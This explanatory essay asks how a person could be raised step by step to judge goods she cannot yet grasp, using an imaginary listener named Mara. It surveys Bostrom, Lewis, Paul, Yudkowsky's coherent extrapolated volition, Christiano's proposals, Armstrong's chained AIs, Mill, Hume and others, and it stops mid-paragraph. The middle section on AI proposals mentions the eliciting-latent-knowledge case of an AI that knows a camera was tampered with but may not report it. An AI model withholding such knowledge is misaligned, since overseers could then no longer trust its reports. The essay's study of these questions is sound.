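# Raising a person's capacities step by step so that they can judge goods they cannot yet understand

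## Why might a person have to change before they can judge some goods?

Raising a person's capacities step by step is a way to test claims about what makes a life good when nobody alive can check them. An AI or another person might tell someone about a good beyond comprehension, which is something that supposedly makes a life better but whose value she cannot now assess, even with a full description. She could take the claim on trust, ignore it, or try to become someone who can assess it, through training, an AI's assistance or a change to her brain.

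The original person is the person before the first step. A step is one limited increase in her capacities, and a chain is the whole series of steps. At each stage, she decides whether the person she would become at the next stage will be a better judge and deserves trust. This decision is called the approval of a step. An enhanced judge is anyone who comes out of one or more steps able to assess more than the original person could. The verdict is the final judge's answer to whether the claimed good is really good.

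Mara, an imaginary listener, likes music and can follow three or four melodies at once on a good day. An AI tells her that there is music with two hundred interwoven voices, which no human can follow, and that it is among the best things a life can contain. The AI offers to show her the score and answer any question. She reads the score, asks her questions and listens to a recording, but it sounds to her like a crowd in a railway station.

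### The chimpanzee analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2003) gives a reason to take claims of this kind seriously. The essay sets out the aims of transhumanism, a loose movement in favour of using technology to extend human capacities. Bostrom observes that chimpanzees lack the cognitive means to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships. Their biology limits what they can think and feel, and there is no reason to suppose that human biology does not limit us too. The ways of living, thinking and relating open to humans are then presumably a tiny part of those that physics permits, and it is not far-fetched that some of the others are extremely valuable. Humans may be unable to understand those goods, just as chimpanzees cannot understand human concerns.

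Bostrom is careful about the kind of impossibility he has in mind. His argument does not need enhanced beings to have concepts that no finite sentence of a human language could express. He compares their way of life to a 200-dimensional hypersphere, which people cannot visualise because they lack the brainpower. The comparison works well because the description is so easy. A hypersphere of radius r, centred on the origin, is the set of points whose coordinates satisfy

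x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₀₀² = r²

and anyone with school algebra can check whether a given point lies on it. Nobody can picture it. A person can therefore have a complete and correct description in front of her, understand every symbol, and still lack the grasp she was after.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a person who begins to hear layers of structure in familiar pieces of music after some modest enhancements. By their 170th birthday, they listen to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Bostrom admits that beyond that point we become less able to imagine such a life. He calls these beings posthuman, meaning that at least one of their general capacities (for health, cognition or emotion) greatly exceeds anything a present human being could reach without new technology.

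The analogy makes it plausible that there are ways of living which human beings cannot imagine, but it does not show that they are good. A chimpanzee is ignorant of human wars and anxieties as well as human music, and Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched. People know that chimpanzees are missing something because people have capacities that chimpanzees lack, but no human being has the further capacities needed to make the same comparison with human life. Mara wanted to check what the AI told her about those ways of living, but she has only its word for what they are like.

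### Could the music already be one of Mara's values?

One might doubt that something far outside a person's understanding is a good for her at all. Bostrom's answer borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) schematically defines a value as a thing of the right sort that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The definition leaves open what attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily or only contingently.

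In the version that Bostrom uses, a thing counts among your values exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as you could. Merely wanting a thing is not enough, because a person can have a want that he would rather not have, as a smoker may when he wants a cigarette.

On this view, value depends on human psychology, but people can still be wrong about it. A disposition can exist without ever being triggered, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Mara may likewise be disposed to want to want the two hundred voices if she were perfectly acquainted with them. If so, the music is already one of her values, although she does not want it and could not say what it is like. Bostrom concludes more generally that some posthuman goods may be values people already have but do not yet comprehend, because they have not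 deliberated clearly enough or lack the faculties that full acquaintance requires. Exploring these goods need not mean abandoning the values one started with.

Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* reports a gentler case of the same kind from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Bach's Mass in B Minor may be among a music lover's musical values even if he does not yet understand or enjoy it, provided he would enjoy it once he was acquainted with it. Vaccari thinks that moving from this case to posthuman values requires people to accept an unknown as a reason, which he argues it cannot be. This seems right as an objection to embracing the AI's claim. Mara can learn from Lewis's theory what would have to be true for the music to be one of her values, but the theory gives her no evidence that it is true. But Bostrom also draws a weaker conclusion, that a serious possibility of something very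 precious is a reason to find out. People act on reasons like that whenever they open a book by an author they have never read.

Finding out is harder for Mara than opening a book, though. Dropping the glass shows whether it is fragile, but if it had to be recast in another material first, the drop would reveal a disposition of the new object. Similarly, Mara's present ears and memory will never give her perfect acquaintance with two hundred voices, so only a changed Mara can meet the condition in the formula. The changed Mara's delight might show what Mara was disposed to value all along, or it might show a disposition that the change created. The difficulty is milder in the Bach example, since the music lover can come to know the Mass with the faculties he has.

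The formula could also count against the AI. Blackford (2021) reports in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar distinguishes moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to present human levels, from radical enhancement, which greatly exceeds them. Agar argues that people who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to stay much as they are.

In her lecture *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) criticized Lewis's theory. She described someone who cares about having spotlessly clean surroundings but doubts that such cleanliness has great value. For this and other reasons, she concluded that Lewis had not successfully defended the theory as an analysis of the ordinary concept of value, though one might still defend it as a proposal to reform the concept.

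In her lecture, Svavarsdóttir also imagines an oracle who announces what has value. The oracle saves people trouble if they ask about value in order to get the right answer. But if they ask in order to go through a certain exercise of thought and feeling, the oracle is unwelcome, like someone who names the murderer when you are on page one of a thriller. Svavarsdóttir suggests that defenders of Lewis's kind of theory should prefer the second understanding of why people ask. On that understanding, the AI has not given Mara what she wanted, even if everything it told her is true.

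### Five gaps

Several different things might prevent Mara from going through the exercise herself, and they call for different remedies.

A person may lack facts that someone else can tell her, such as how long a piece of music lasts, how people compose one, or what its listeners report.

A person may lack the concepts needed to judge a good. Someone who doesn't know that a theme can be turned upside down can read a correct analysis of a fugue and get nothing from it, and music with two hundred voices would presumably have forms that no human language has named yet. Teaching can supply many of these concepts, but it is less clear that it could supply all of them, since an explanation may be finite and still far too long for anyone to use.

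She may lack a sense or a feeling. Some animals have sonar or magnetic orientation, and Bostrom sees no fundamental obstacle to giving people infrared vision. In a later essay, he adds that there may be emotions our species never evolved the neural machinery to feel. He compares today's adults to a child who cannot see why grown-ups make such a fuss about romantic love. A feeling of that sort might be what matters most in the music.

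Mara may have too little memory or attention to judge a piece of music with 200 voices. The four voices of a fugue form six pairs, while 200 voices form 19,900 (200 × 199 ÷ 2). If the beauty of the music lies in how the voices answer one another, she could understand any one of those relations with the AI's help and still never hear them together. As in the hypersphere example, she would have all the facts and concepts but be unable to hold them in mind at once.

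Or she may not yet care about the features that make the music good. People sometimes follow every line of a piece and are bored by it, so they could come to appreciate it without hearing anything new in it. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, argues that even a familiar kind of experience can transform someone, because her perspective and social surroundings may allow her to appreciate elements she missed before.

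By definition, a good is beyond a person's comprehension only if they still could not understand it after a full description. A lack of facts alone therefore would not put the music beyond Mara's comprehension. Any of the other four gaps could, at least if the missing concepts are hard enough.

Gaining a concept, a sense or a larger memory gives Mara more to judge, but coming to care about something new changes the standard she judges by. If she hears everything in the music and still doesn't care for it, she may be failing to appreciate it, or she may be right, in which case there is no gap to fill. In practice the changes may be hard to separate. The character in the 2008 essay concentrates better and remembers more, and also stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, in favour of new friends and subjects that now seem more significant. Bostrom writes that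 this life has improved by any reasonable criteria, though the old friends might disagree about the criteria.

### What description leaves out

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why talking may never close some of these gaps. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) begins with Dracula offering you a single chance, tonight, to become a vampire. You have toured the castles and interviewed the residents, who are all enthusiastic. A friend who has already accepted says that he was also unsure at first, that you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one, and that he knows you well and is sure you will be happy. You have learned as much as a human can beforehand, but you still do not know what it is like to be a vampire.

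Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative when it is of a new kind and a person can learn what it is like only by having it. An experience is personally transformative when it changes a core preference or the way a person understands who she is. A transformative experience in the strict sense does both, and typically the first change leads to the second. Having the experience makes a person newly able to imagine and simulate situations that involve it. She uses these abilities to discover more about the experience, and what she discovers may change what she cares about. If that is right, giving Mara the feeling she lacks may also produce the concern she lacks.

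Description fails here because it draws on experiences that the hearer has already had. Paul asks her readers to look at the sky and describe its colour without using colour words, as they would have to for someone who has never seen colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* connects this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has lived her whole life in a black and white room. Even if Mary knows the physics of colour and has read extensive testimony about red, she does not seem to know what seeing red is like until she sees it.

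Some philosophers think Paul makes the barrier too high. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence about what parenthood is like. Amy Kind holds that imagination comes in degrees and that a person with enough of it can use an evening of babysitting to imagine life as a parent. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, which miss details we could in principle have worked out. Crockett (2026) notes in *Transformative Experience* that others think testimony can be enough for a rational choice even where imagination fails. Paul accepts that people should consult experts and friends, but argues that friends can only report what it was like for them.

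According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the replies that rely on similar experience or on imagination are weakest for extreme changes such as gaining or losing a sense. Mara's case is less extreme. She can hear, and she knows what it is like when a fourth voice joins three, so she can scale up a little in Kind's manner and form some idea of what six voices would offer. It is hard to believe that she can get to two hundred this way. Her guess about the music may be better than nothing and still fall short of a judgement.

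Statistics would help Mara less than one might expect. Suppose nine in ten enhanced listeners call the music the best thing in their lives. Sarah Moss argues that such a figure gives a person knowledge of her own chances only if she knows she does not belong to a group for which the figure is different. The people who volunteered for enhancement may have been unusually devoted to music, and Mara may have no way to tell whether she is like them in the relevant respect. If she would be the first enhanced listener, there would be no statistics. Paul raises another difficulty in discussing vampires, which is that the bite may have twisted the desires of everyone who recommends it.

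Mara is in one respect worse off than the people in most of Paul's examples. One of these examples is the durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can convey to a person who has not tried it. Crockett uses it to illustrate epistemic transformation without any deeper change to the person. Someone who doesn't know the taste of durian can learn it by eating some, but Mara has already heard the recording and learned nothing from it. She has to become capable of having the experience before she can learn from it, so her situation is closer to that of the person facing Dracula.

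Mara might also lose knowledge by changing. Crockett lists it as an open question whether such transformations leave a person unable to recover what things were like for her before. An enhanced Mara might then be unable to remember why four voices used to be enough. Experiments can give only limited help with this question, because researchers can rarely produce transformative experiences on demand in a laboratory, although studies of psychedelic drugs are the notable exception. Blackford adds a related worry that radical enhancement would alter the standards by which people later assess their decision to enhance. We would expect Mara to judge the music favourably after her enhancement if it is as good as the AI claims, but also if the procedure reliably produces people who like that music.

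Bostrom thinks that careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable for understanding what such options mean, which suggests changing Mara a little at a time and letting her explore after each change. Whether that would work depends on whether anything can make her able to judge the music and, if the listener who results from these changes declares it good, whether that verdict would be Mara's. This second question may or may not be the same as whether the listener is still Mara.

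## Who has proposed raising the judge by steps, and how would it work?

Bostrom had people in Mara's position in mind when he recommended exploring a little at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong proposed more detailed procedures for deciding what goal to give a very powerful AI. They did not trust people today to write that goal down, since we may be wrong about what is good or unable to understand it. So they looked for ways to use the judgement of wiser minds that do not exist yet. Mara needs to do the same for a smaller question.

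### Changing living people

Bostrom thinks education, philosophical contemplation and moral self-scrutiny can take a person only so far, and that going further means altering the human organism. He says little about how the exploring would proceed, but one can piece together a procedure. A person gains a capacity and lives with it for a while. She then knows better what the next change would involve, and can decide which parts of herself she would give up for it. Bostrom suspects that she could not decide this in advance. Mara may insist today that she would never trade away her pleasure in a simple tune. After a year of following eight voices, she might no longer care about that pleasure, or she might miss it so much that she goes no further.

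Bostrom also holds that a person can survive larger additions to her capacities than subtractions from them, which suggests adding first and giving things up later. Mara would not have to discover everything herself, because explorers can learn from one another's experiences and from works of the imagination. Bostrom does not say how large each step should be. Presumably the person decides whether to go on, since transhumanists emphasize individual choice.

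In this procedure, Mara's ears and memory really change, and she judges the music after hearing it. The drawback is that every mistake affects a living person. If the fifth step leaves her unable to enjoy songs, she has to live with that or hope someone can undo it. A machine that could predict what she would say after each change would spare her the risk.

### Predicting the changed person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper about what to have a superintelligent AI do, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a machine should make predictions of this kind for the whole human species. He introduced the idea with the example of a man called Fred.

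Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from his volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To find someone's volition, a machine uses information about him, perhaps including a complete readout of his brain, to calculate what he would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky calls this calculation the dynamic, and admits that for now it amounts to "something complicated".

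He then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition implies about the code of a safe AI. Fred would need years of teaching. He would have to learn new skills, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Chance events along the way would produce different Freds who wrote different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. Still, some of his present wishes are already relevant. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips.

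Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to rely on an extrapolation:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone explained the mistake, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious to him. At long distance, he would find it blankly incomprehensible.
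- *Spread* is unpredictability. The machine may find only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain indignantly if he did not.

Yudkowsky's dynamic can at least reach the value of the two hundred voices, which for Mara is at long distance. It predicts what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He extends "thought faster" to include thinking better and having more neurons, so the predicted Mara could have enough memory for two hundred voices.

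Becoming more like the person one wishes to be can change one's aims as well as one's abilities. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The machine finds that Fred actually hates Steve, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition and classes the extrapolation as medium distance. At each stage, the machine is also supposed to check which of his desires Fred would want it to count.

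The word "coherent" in the title refers to combining everybody's volitions. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The extrapolation also makes sense for one person. The page *normative extrapolated volition*, on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would drop the idea after a long talk about revenge's long-run effects on civilisations.

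Yudkowsky wanted a "no" to count for more than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can comprehend. He thinks this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the machine predicts that an enhanced Mara would adore the music, it should keep the score safe but not push her towards an operation. If it predicts that she would bitterly regret the operation, the warning should carry weight even though she cannot follow the reasons. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

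These rules would protect Mara well, but Yudkowsky partly withdrew them before the document was finished. He had come to see the dynamic as a first draft, meant mainly to find out what procedure people would prefer instead. He worried that rules about how much agreement an action requires could make the draft too hard to replace, so he would keep them at the start only if they did not interfere.

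Even with the rules in place, Mara would only have replaced an AI's claim that the music is good with an AI's claim that her enhanced self would think so. This is some progress if she can test the AI's predictions about her in cases she understands. Yudkowsky would not let one person treat another this way. Between friends, he thinks, nobody should extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer.

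### From a hypothetical person to tomorrow's person

Yudkowsky never said exactly what the dynamic computes. Christiano (2012) tried to define it precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's goal through a procedure for finding out what is good, instead of stating what is good. Christiano's procedure starts with an emulation of a human being, a computer model detailed enough to think as that person does. He puts the emulation in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing resources and takes whatever values it eventually settles on as the AI's goal. The AI can reason about what the result would probably be without running the computation, which might take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, one can be confident that a competent accountant would find an error without doing the accounts oneself.

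Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. An emulated Mara, for example, would have as many years and as much computing power as she liked, and could raise herself to two hundred voices by any route she chose, without anyone outside approving her steps. The outcome would therefore depend on whether Mara had enough sense at the start to use that freedom well.

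Nine years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described a different scheme. Most of their report is about an AI that predicts what a security camera will show. The AI may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, although the footage looks fine, and they want to train it to say so. In an appendix they suppose that this problem has been solved for plain questions that people can understand. The AI still could not usefully answer "How good would this future be?", because the answer might depend on ideas that nobody has yet. So they propose reaching it through a series of people, in four moves:

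1. A person judges only her local situation, meaning roughly what happens to her over the next 24 hours. She also judges whom she would trust to decide for her. By default she trusts herself as she will be in the near future, but she can name someone else if she thinks they would be wiser.
2. She picks her favourite delegate from among the people who might exist in the futures that her AI is considering.
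3. The delegate picks a further delegate in the same way, and so on many times, which should give a sequence of smarter and smarter people.
4. The later delegates have grown enough to hold opinions about matters that the original person cannot understand. She sets a value on those matters by deferring to them.

If H₀ is the original person and Hₜ is the delegate after t choices, the rule is

Hₜ₊₁ = the candidate to whom Hₜ would most like to delegate

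and after a very long run the AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate would really be choosing among probability distributions over people. Christiano and colleagues admit that combining the preferences of all the people in a distribution raises questions that they have not settled.

Each choice is meant to be easy. One candidate might be the person as she will be tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another the same person if it does not. Perhaps one of them missed a meal. The chooser considers what happened to each candidate and how much she likes it, without trying to work out the consequences for the next thousand years.

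The people in this scheme are still predictions, as they were in 2012, but now they are predictions of people who might actually live. When a reader asked Christiano why he had changed the definition, he answered mainly that any AI able to gain power in the world must already be good at forecasting real events and simple facts about people, but might be hopeless at reasoning about an immense abstract computation. He had a lesser worry that hypothetical people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, he would like every delegate's life to be indistinguishable from a real one, so that nobody in the sequence thinks she is there only to work out an AI's goals.

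The reader pointed out that the sequence might lead to futures so improbable that the AI had never needed to understand them. Christiano hopes to avoid this by choosing delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist. He also noted that a later delegate may realize that something early in her history was a mistake, but keep quiet because correcting it would mean that she never existed.

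### Mara's delegates

Mara can follow four voices at once. Her AI describes three versions of herself she could be tomorrow evening, after a day spent doing listening exercises, having a small implant fitted, or going to work as usual. She asks whether each has eaten or is in pain, and how each is getting on with her sister. Christiano and colleagues suggest that two AIs could also argue in front of her about which of the three deserves her trust, each supporting its predictions with honest answers about the future. She chooses the Mara who did the exercises as her delegate, and the AI predicts whom that Mara would choose as the next one. If each delegate can on average follow a tenth more voices than the one before, the forty-second can follow more than two hundred (4 × 1.1⁴² ≈ 219).

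Christiano and colleagues do not expect an AI to predict in any detail what distant people will think, so they don't think it could tell the original Mara, who still hears four voices, what the forty-second Mara thinks of the music. They hope it can still act well, since it can tell that those people would want to have stayed safe and to have the means to act on whatever they conclude. The AI would therefore look after Mara, put money aside for her training and keep the score from being lost. Judging the piece would have to wait until a living Mara, or a successor, could hear it. For Mara, the scheme is close to Bostrom's exploration, with an AI added to protect the explorer.

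Christiano and colleagues openly accept this wait. They assume that people would be content with AIs that mostly do the basics while humans figure out what they want, and that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy. They also assume that both the AI and the people involved can reason at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do in the report. The wait could be hard on Mara, because if the chain takes longer than a lifetime, only her successors may hear the music.

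Each delegate might also make a small mistake, and these mistakes could add up to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues compare the process to a bucket brigade and call this risk essentially inevitable, because people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair when the steps are books, conversations and listening exercises, but less reassuring when they are brain implants, with which people have hardly any experience. Whether a series of sound approvals produces a sound final judge is a separate problem.

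The AI's honest answers would protect Mara against the crudest frauds. Suppose a tiny machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that would normally recall the capital of France, and it makes him say "Paris". Christiano and colleagues want an AI that would not say he gave this answer because he learned it at school, which is plainly false. Mara could presumably learn from such an AI whether a future self praises the music because she followed it or because a device is moving her lips. But the AI need not explain causes for which she has no concepts, and may attribute them to chance, so she might not discover a subtle change to her tastes by asking.

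Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designs so that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. As a defence, they propose comparing her with the people she would have become in other futures that looked equally good to her beforehand. If nearly all of those people think making paperclips is a bad idea, the AI should discount the one who likes it, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

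They also describe a case in which this defence fails. If people slowly go mad unless the air has one particular composition, and the AI considers hundreds of compositions, then most of the people in its predictions will be mad, and going by the majority will favour madness. The proposal therefore lets the AI depart from the majority when some condition is the closest to those humans are adapted to.

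This is a problem for Mara. Suppose ten implants look equally good to her today. With nine, she would hear all two hundred voices and feel little, but with the tenth she would be overjoyed. Using the comparison, the AI would discount her joy as possible manipulation, though the tenth implant may be the only one that works properly, like the one kind of air in which people stay sane. The exception for familiar conditions would not help, because humans did not adapt to any of the implants. Christiano and colleagues describe the whole defence as their current best guess and expect many complications. As it stands, it would tend to reject rare goods along with rare frauds. Rejecting a rare good may be the safer error when an AI has something to gain from persuading her.

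### A chain of AIs

One could also leave Mara as she is and raise the AIs by steps. Armstrong (2008) told a mailing list about his unpublished manuscript *Chaining God*, dated October 2007, on how to design the moral system of a developing AI. He assumed that self-improving AI is possible and will go far beyond what we can imagine. In a seminar abstract, he said his approach reduces the hard problem of friendliness (making an AI that is good for people) to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

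According to a summary on LessWrong, people cannot understand the most advanced AI well enough to trust it, but they can understand and trust a much simpler one. The simple AI checks that a slightly more advanced AI is trustworthy, that one checks the next, and so on. In LessWrong's *AGI Chaining*, each AI improves only a copy of itself, so that it understands the AI it has made.

Armstrong concedes that the method limits how far each AI can improve on its maker, since the maker must be able to follow the improvement. Supervision at every level also slows development, and any restart must begin with an AI simple enough for people to understand. He thinks the chain would be unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future, because it would learn only from present human values, and he lists several ways the idea might never work at all.

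The chain's reliance on present values matters most for Mara, because it might cause the chain to miss music that no present person can value. If trust really does pass from link to link, the chain would give her a better reason to believe the AI at the top than she had to believe the AI that first told her about the music. But the music would still sound to her like a crowd in a railway station.

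| Proposal | Who changes | Real or predicted change | Who approves each step | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Living people | Real | The person taking the step | When the person chooses; he sets no end point |
| Yudkowsky | Models of everyone now alive | Predicted | The machine, by predicting which desires people would want it to count | When wishes agree clearly enough to act on; if they are too chaotic, it stops without an answer |
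| Christiano | One emulated person in a hypothetical environment | Predicted | The emulated person | When the emulated person settles on values |
| Christiano and colleagues | A sequence of possible future people | Predicted, though the people might really live | Each delegate, who chooses the next | After a very long run of choices |
| Armstrong | AIs | Real | People for the first AI, then each AI for its successor | No fixed end, but no AI may outrun its maker's understanding |

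Actually changing Mara would produce someone who has heard the music, whereas a machine predicting the change would only forecast what that person would say. A forecast is easier to get, and Mara can ignore it if she doesn't like it. She can also ask for forecasts along many different routes but live through only one. But if no enhanced listener has ever existed, the machine would be forecasting a reaction to an experience nobody has had, with no known case to check its method against. A sensible mixture might be to let a few volunteers go a short way, check whether the machine predicted their reports correctly, and rely on its forecasts only a little beyond that point.

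### Handing the reflection to AIs

A rival view is that people should build AIs that reason well about what is good and accept their conclusions, instead of trying to become better judges themselves. This would be much faster than raising people's capacities, and nobody would have to undergo irreversible changes to find out whether they were worthwhile. Competition is another reason, because if some people defer to AIs and act at once, those who improve themselves slowly may have little influence left by the time they reach a conclusion.

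Christiano and colleagues see the same danger but respond differently. They want AIs to protect people who grow cautiously, so that those people can stay competitive and relevant. Their scheme still lets any delegate hand the decision to a machine instead of a future self, and they allow that this might improve matters. Yudkowsky gives the machine all of the work but requires it to follow its prediction of what people would come to want. If it predicts that people would not want a machine to predict them, the attempt is supposed to end harmlessly.

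Much of the disagreement is about whether the music's value depends on Mara. If any sufficiently able mind could discover that the music is good, she does not need to judge it herself, just as most of us do not need to check proofs in advanced mathematics. On Lewis's theory, the music's value for Mara depends on her own dispositions, which an AI's enjoyment of the music would not establish. Handing the reflection over to the AI would therefore still require it to predict how an enhanced Mara would respond.

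The other main disagreement is about who would notice a mistake. If Mara hands everything over today, she will see only the AI's conclusion about the music, and she cannot yet tell whether it is a good one. In a chain of living people, someone always understands the latest stage, though that person may have gone wrong in a way they cannot detect either.

Christiano's scheme lets Mara put off the decision. She could take twenty steps and then choose a machine for the remaining twenty-two, when she would know more than she does now about what she was asking it to judge. Waiting seems better than handing over at the start, unless the competition is so fierce that she would never reach the twentieth step.

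## Can long training teach a person to see a good they could not see before?

The delegate Mara chose had spent a day on listening exercises. Training like this is the only kind of step with a long record. Many people have come to love chess, dry wine or string quartets that once bored them, and philosophers have often treated such people as authorities on the things they learned to love. But someone who spends years with a thing may grow fond of it whether or not it is good.

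### Judges who know both pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposes that people who know both of two pleasures should judge which is better. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. For a pleasure to count as higher in quality, the judges must also prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and refuse to give it up for any amount of the other pleasure that they are able to enjoy. If the judges disagree, the majority decides.

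Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. Mara, too, knows only her own side when it comes to the two hundred voices, and so far nobody knows both. For music in six or eight voices, though, she can ask trained musicians who also enjoy simple songs.

Mill knew that many people who can enjoy the higher pleasures gradually give them up. He replied that the capacity for them is a tender plant that easily dies for lack of nourishment, and he doubted that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower. This reply lets him dismiss any counterexample to his test. If a musician gives up fugues for pop songs, Mill can always suppose that she has lost her ear for fugues. A fair test needs evidence of the capacity other than the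 preference.

David Hume described such a sign a century earlier, in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one says he tastes a little leather and the other a little iron. The others laugh at both men until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

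The kinsmen had what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture, however faint. Delicacy is one of his five marks of a true judge, along with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of people who have all five. Most of these marks come from training or improve with it. Hume thinks a judge should go through any important work more than once, because on first acquaintance the judge's thoughts are too hurried to see how its parts relate.

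In Mara's music, the score serves as the key. Suppose after some training she says the seventh voice repeats the third voice's tune upside down, eleven seconds later. Anyone can check this in the score. If she keeps being right about things she could not hear before, the training has taught her to hear more, whatever it has done to her tastes.

But the key proves only that there was leather and iron in the wine, not that a taste of leather makes wine worse. Similarly, the score cannot show that an upside-down tune is beautiful. For that, Hume relies on the agreement of good judges over time. Homer, for example, pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day. Hume also accepts that some differences of taste are nobody's fault. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. If the trained Mara loves dense counterpoint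 and the untrained Mara loves songs, perhaps neither has made a mistake.

### Why would anyone begin?

A person who cannot yet see the value of a thing seems to have no reason to spend years learning to see it. Alasdair MacIntyre offers one answer in *After Virtue* (1981), using the example of a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy to play once a week, and as much again for each win, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. The adult hopes that the child will one day play for the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity of chess itself. Cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose in playing.

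MacIntyre distinguishes the goods internal to a practice from external goods such as candy, money and prestige, which people can get in many other ways. One can get the internal goods of chess only by playing chess or a similar game, and MacIntyre holds that people without the relevant experience are not competent to judge them. A beginner therefore has to accept correction before she can see that it is right. MacIntyre says, for example, that someone who starts listening to music without accepting that he cannot yet judge it will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets.

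This is good advice from a sound teacher, but a fraud would give it too. If Mara must distrust her ear as long as the music bores her, she cannot use her boredom as evidence against the music. MacIntyre's learners at least inherit standards that a long line of earlier players argued about and changed. Music for two hundred voices has no such tradition, and the AI would be the only teacher.

A reward such as candy also doesn't explain a learner who already wants to care about what she is learning. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives the example of a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to value classical music. The student can't be acting on a full appreciation of the music, because then she would not need the class. If she were acting only for the grade, the grade would satisfy her, and she would not think she was missing anything. She sees that the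 music has some value, but she understands that value poorly and wants to understand it better.

Callard calls such a learner's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she does not yet have. One side of a proleptic reason appeals to the person as she is now, and may be simply that she wants her teacher's approval. The other side reflects the person she is trying to become, who would listen for the sake of the music. The learner knows that her present reason is inadequate and expects to replace it. Callard thinks people usually acquire values through long work, unlike the person in L. A. Paul's example who has one night to decide whether to accept Dracula's offer to become a vampire. Each stage of that work gives the learner a slightly better view of what she is working towards.

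Callard's account fits Mara's first few steps. She already enjoys the moment when a fourth voice joins three, and she suspects that she is missing something in music for five. The account fits music for two hundred voices less well, because so far that music has only sounded to her like a railway station. She could still aspire one step at a time, so that when she can follow twenty voices, she partly grasps thirty. But the account explains how it can be reasonable to start learning. It does not guarantee that there is anything to learn, since a recruit to a foolish cult can also say that she half understands its teaching and hopes to understand it fully.

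### Liking what one has seen before

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they do not remember the encounters. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. If it is strong enough, it could explain why graduates of any training are happy with it.

The psychologist James Cutting (2003) investigated whether mere exposure helps to keep famous paintings famous. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by one artist and matched for style, period and subject. To estimate how often people had seen each picture, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found the pictures 4,232 times in 980 books. He then showed the pairs to 166 students for about eight seconds each and asked which picture they liked better. They chose the more often reproduced one 59% of the time, although they claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of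 the pictures. Students who had taken an art history course showed the same 59% preference.

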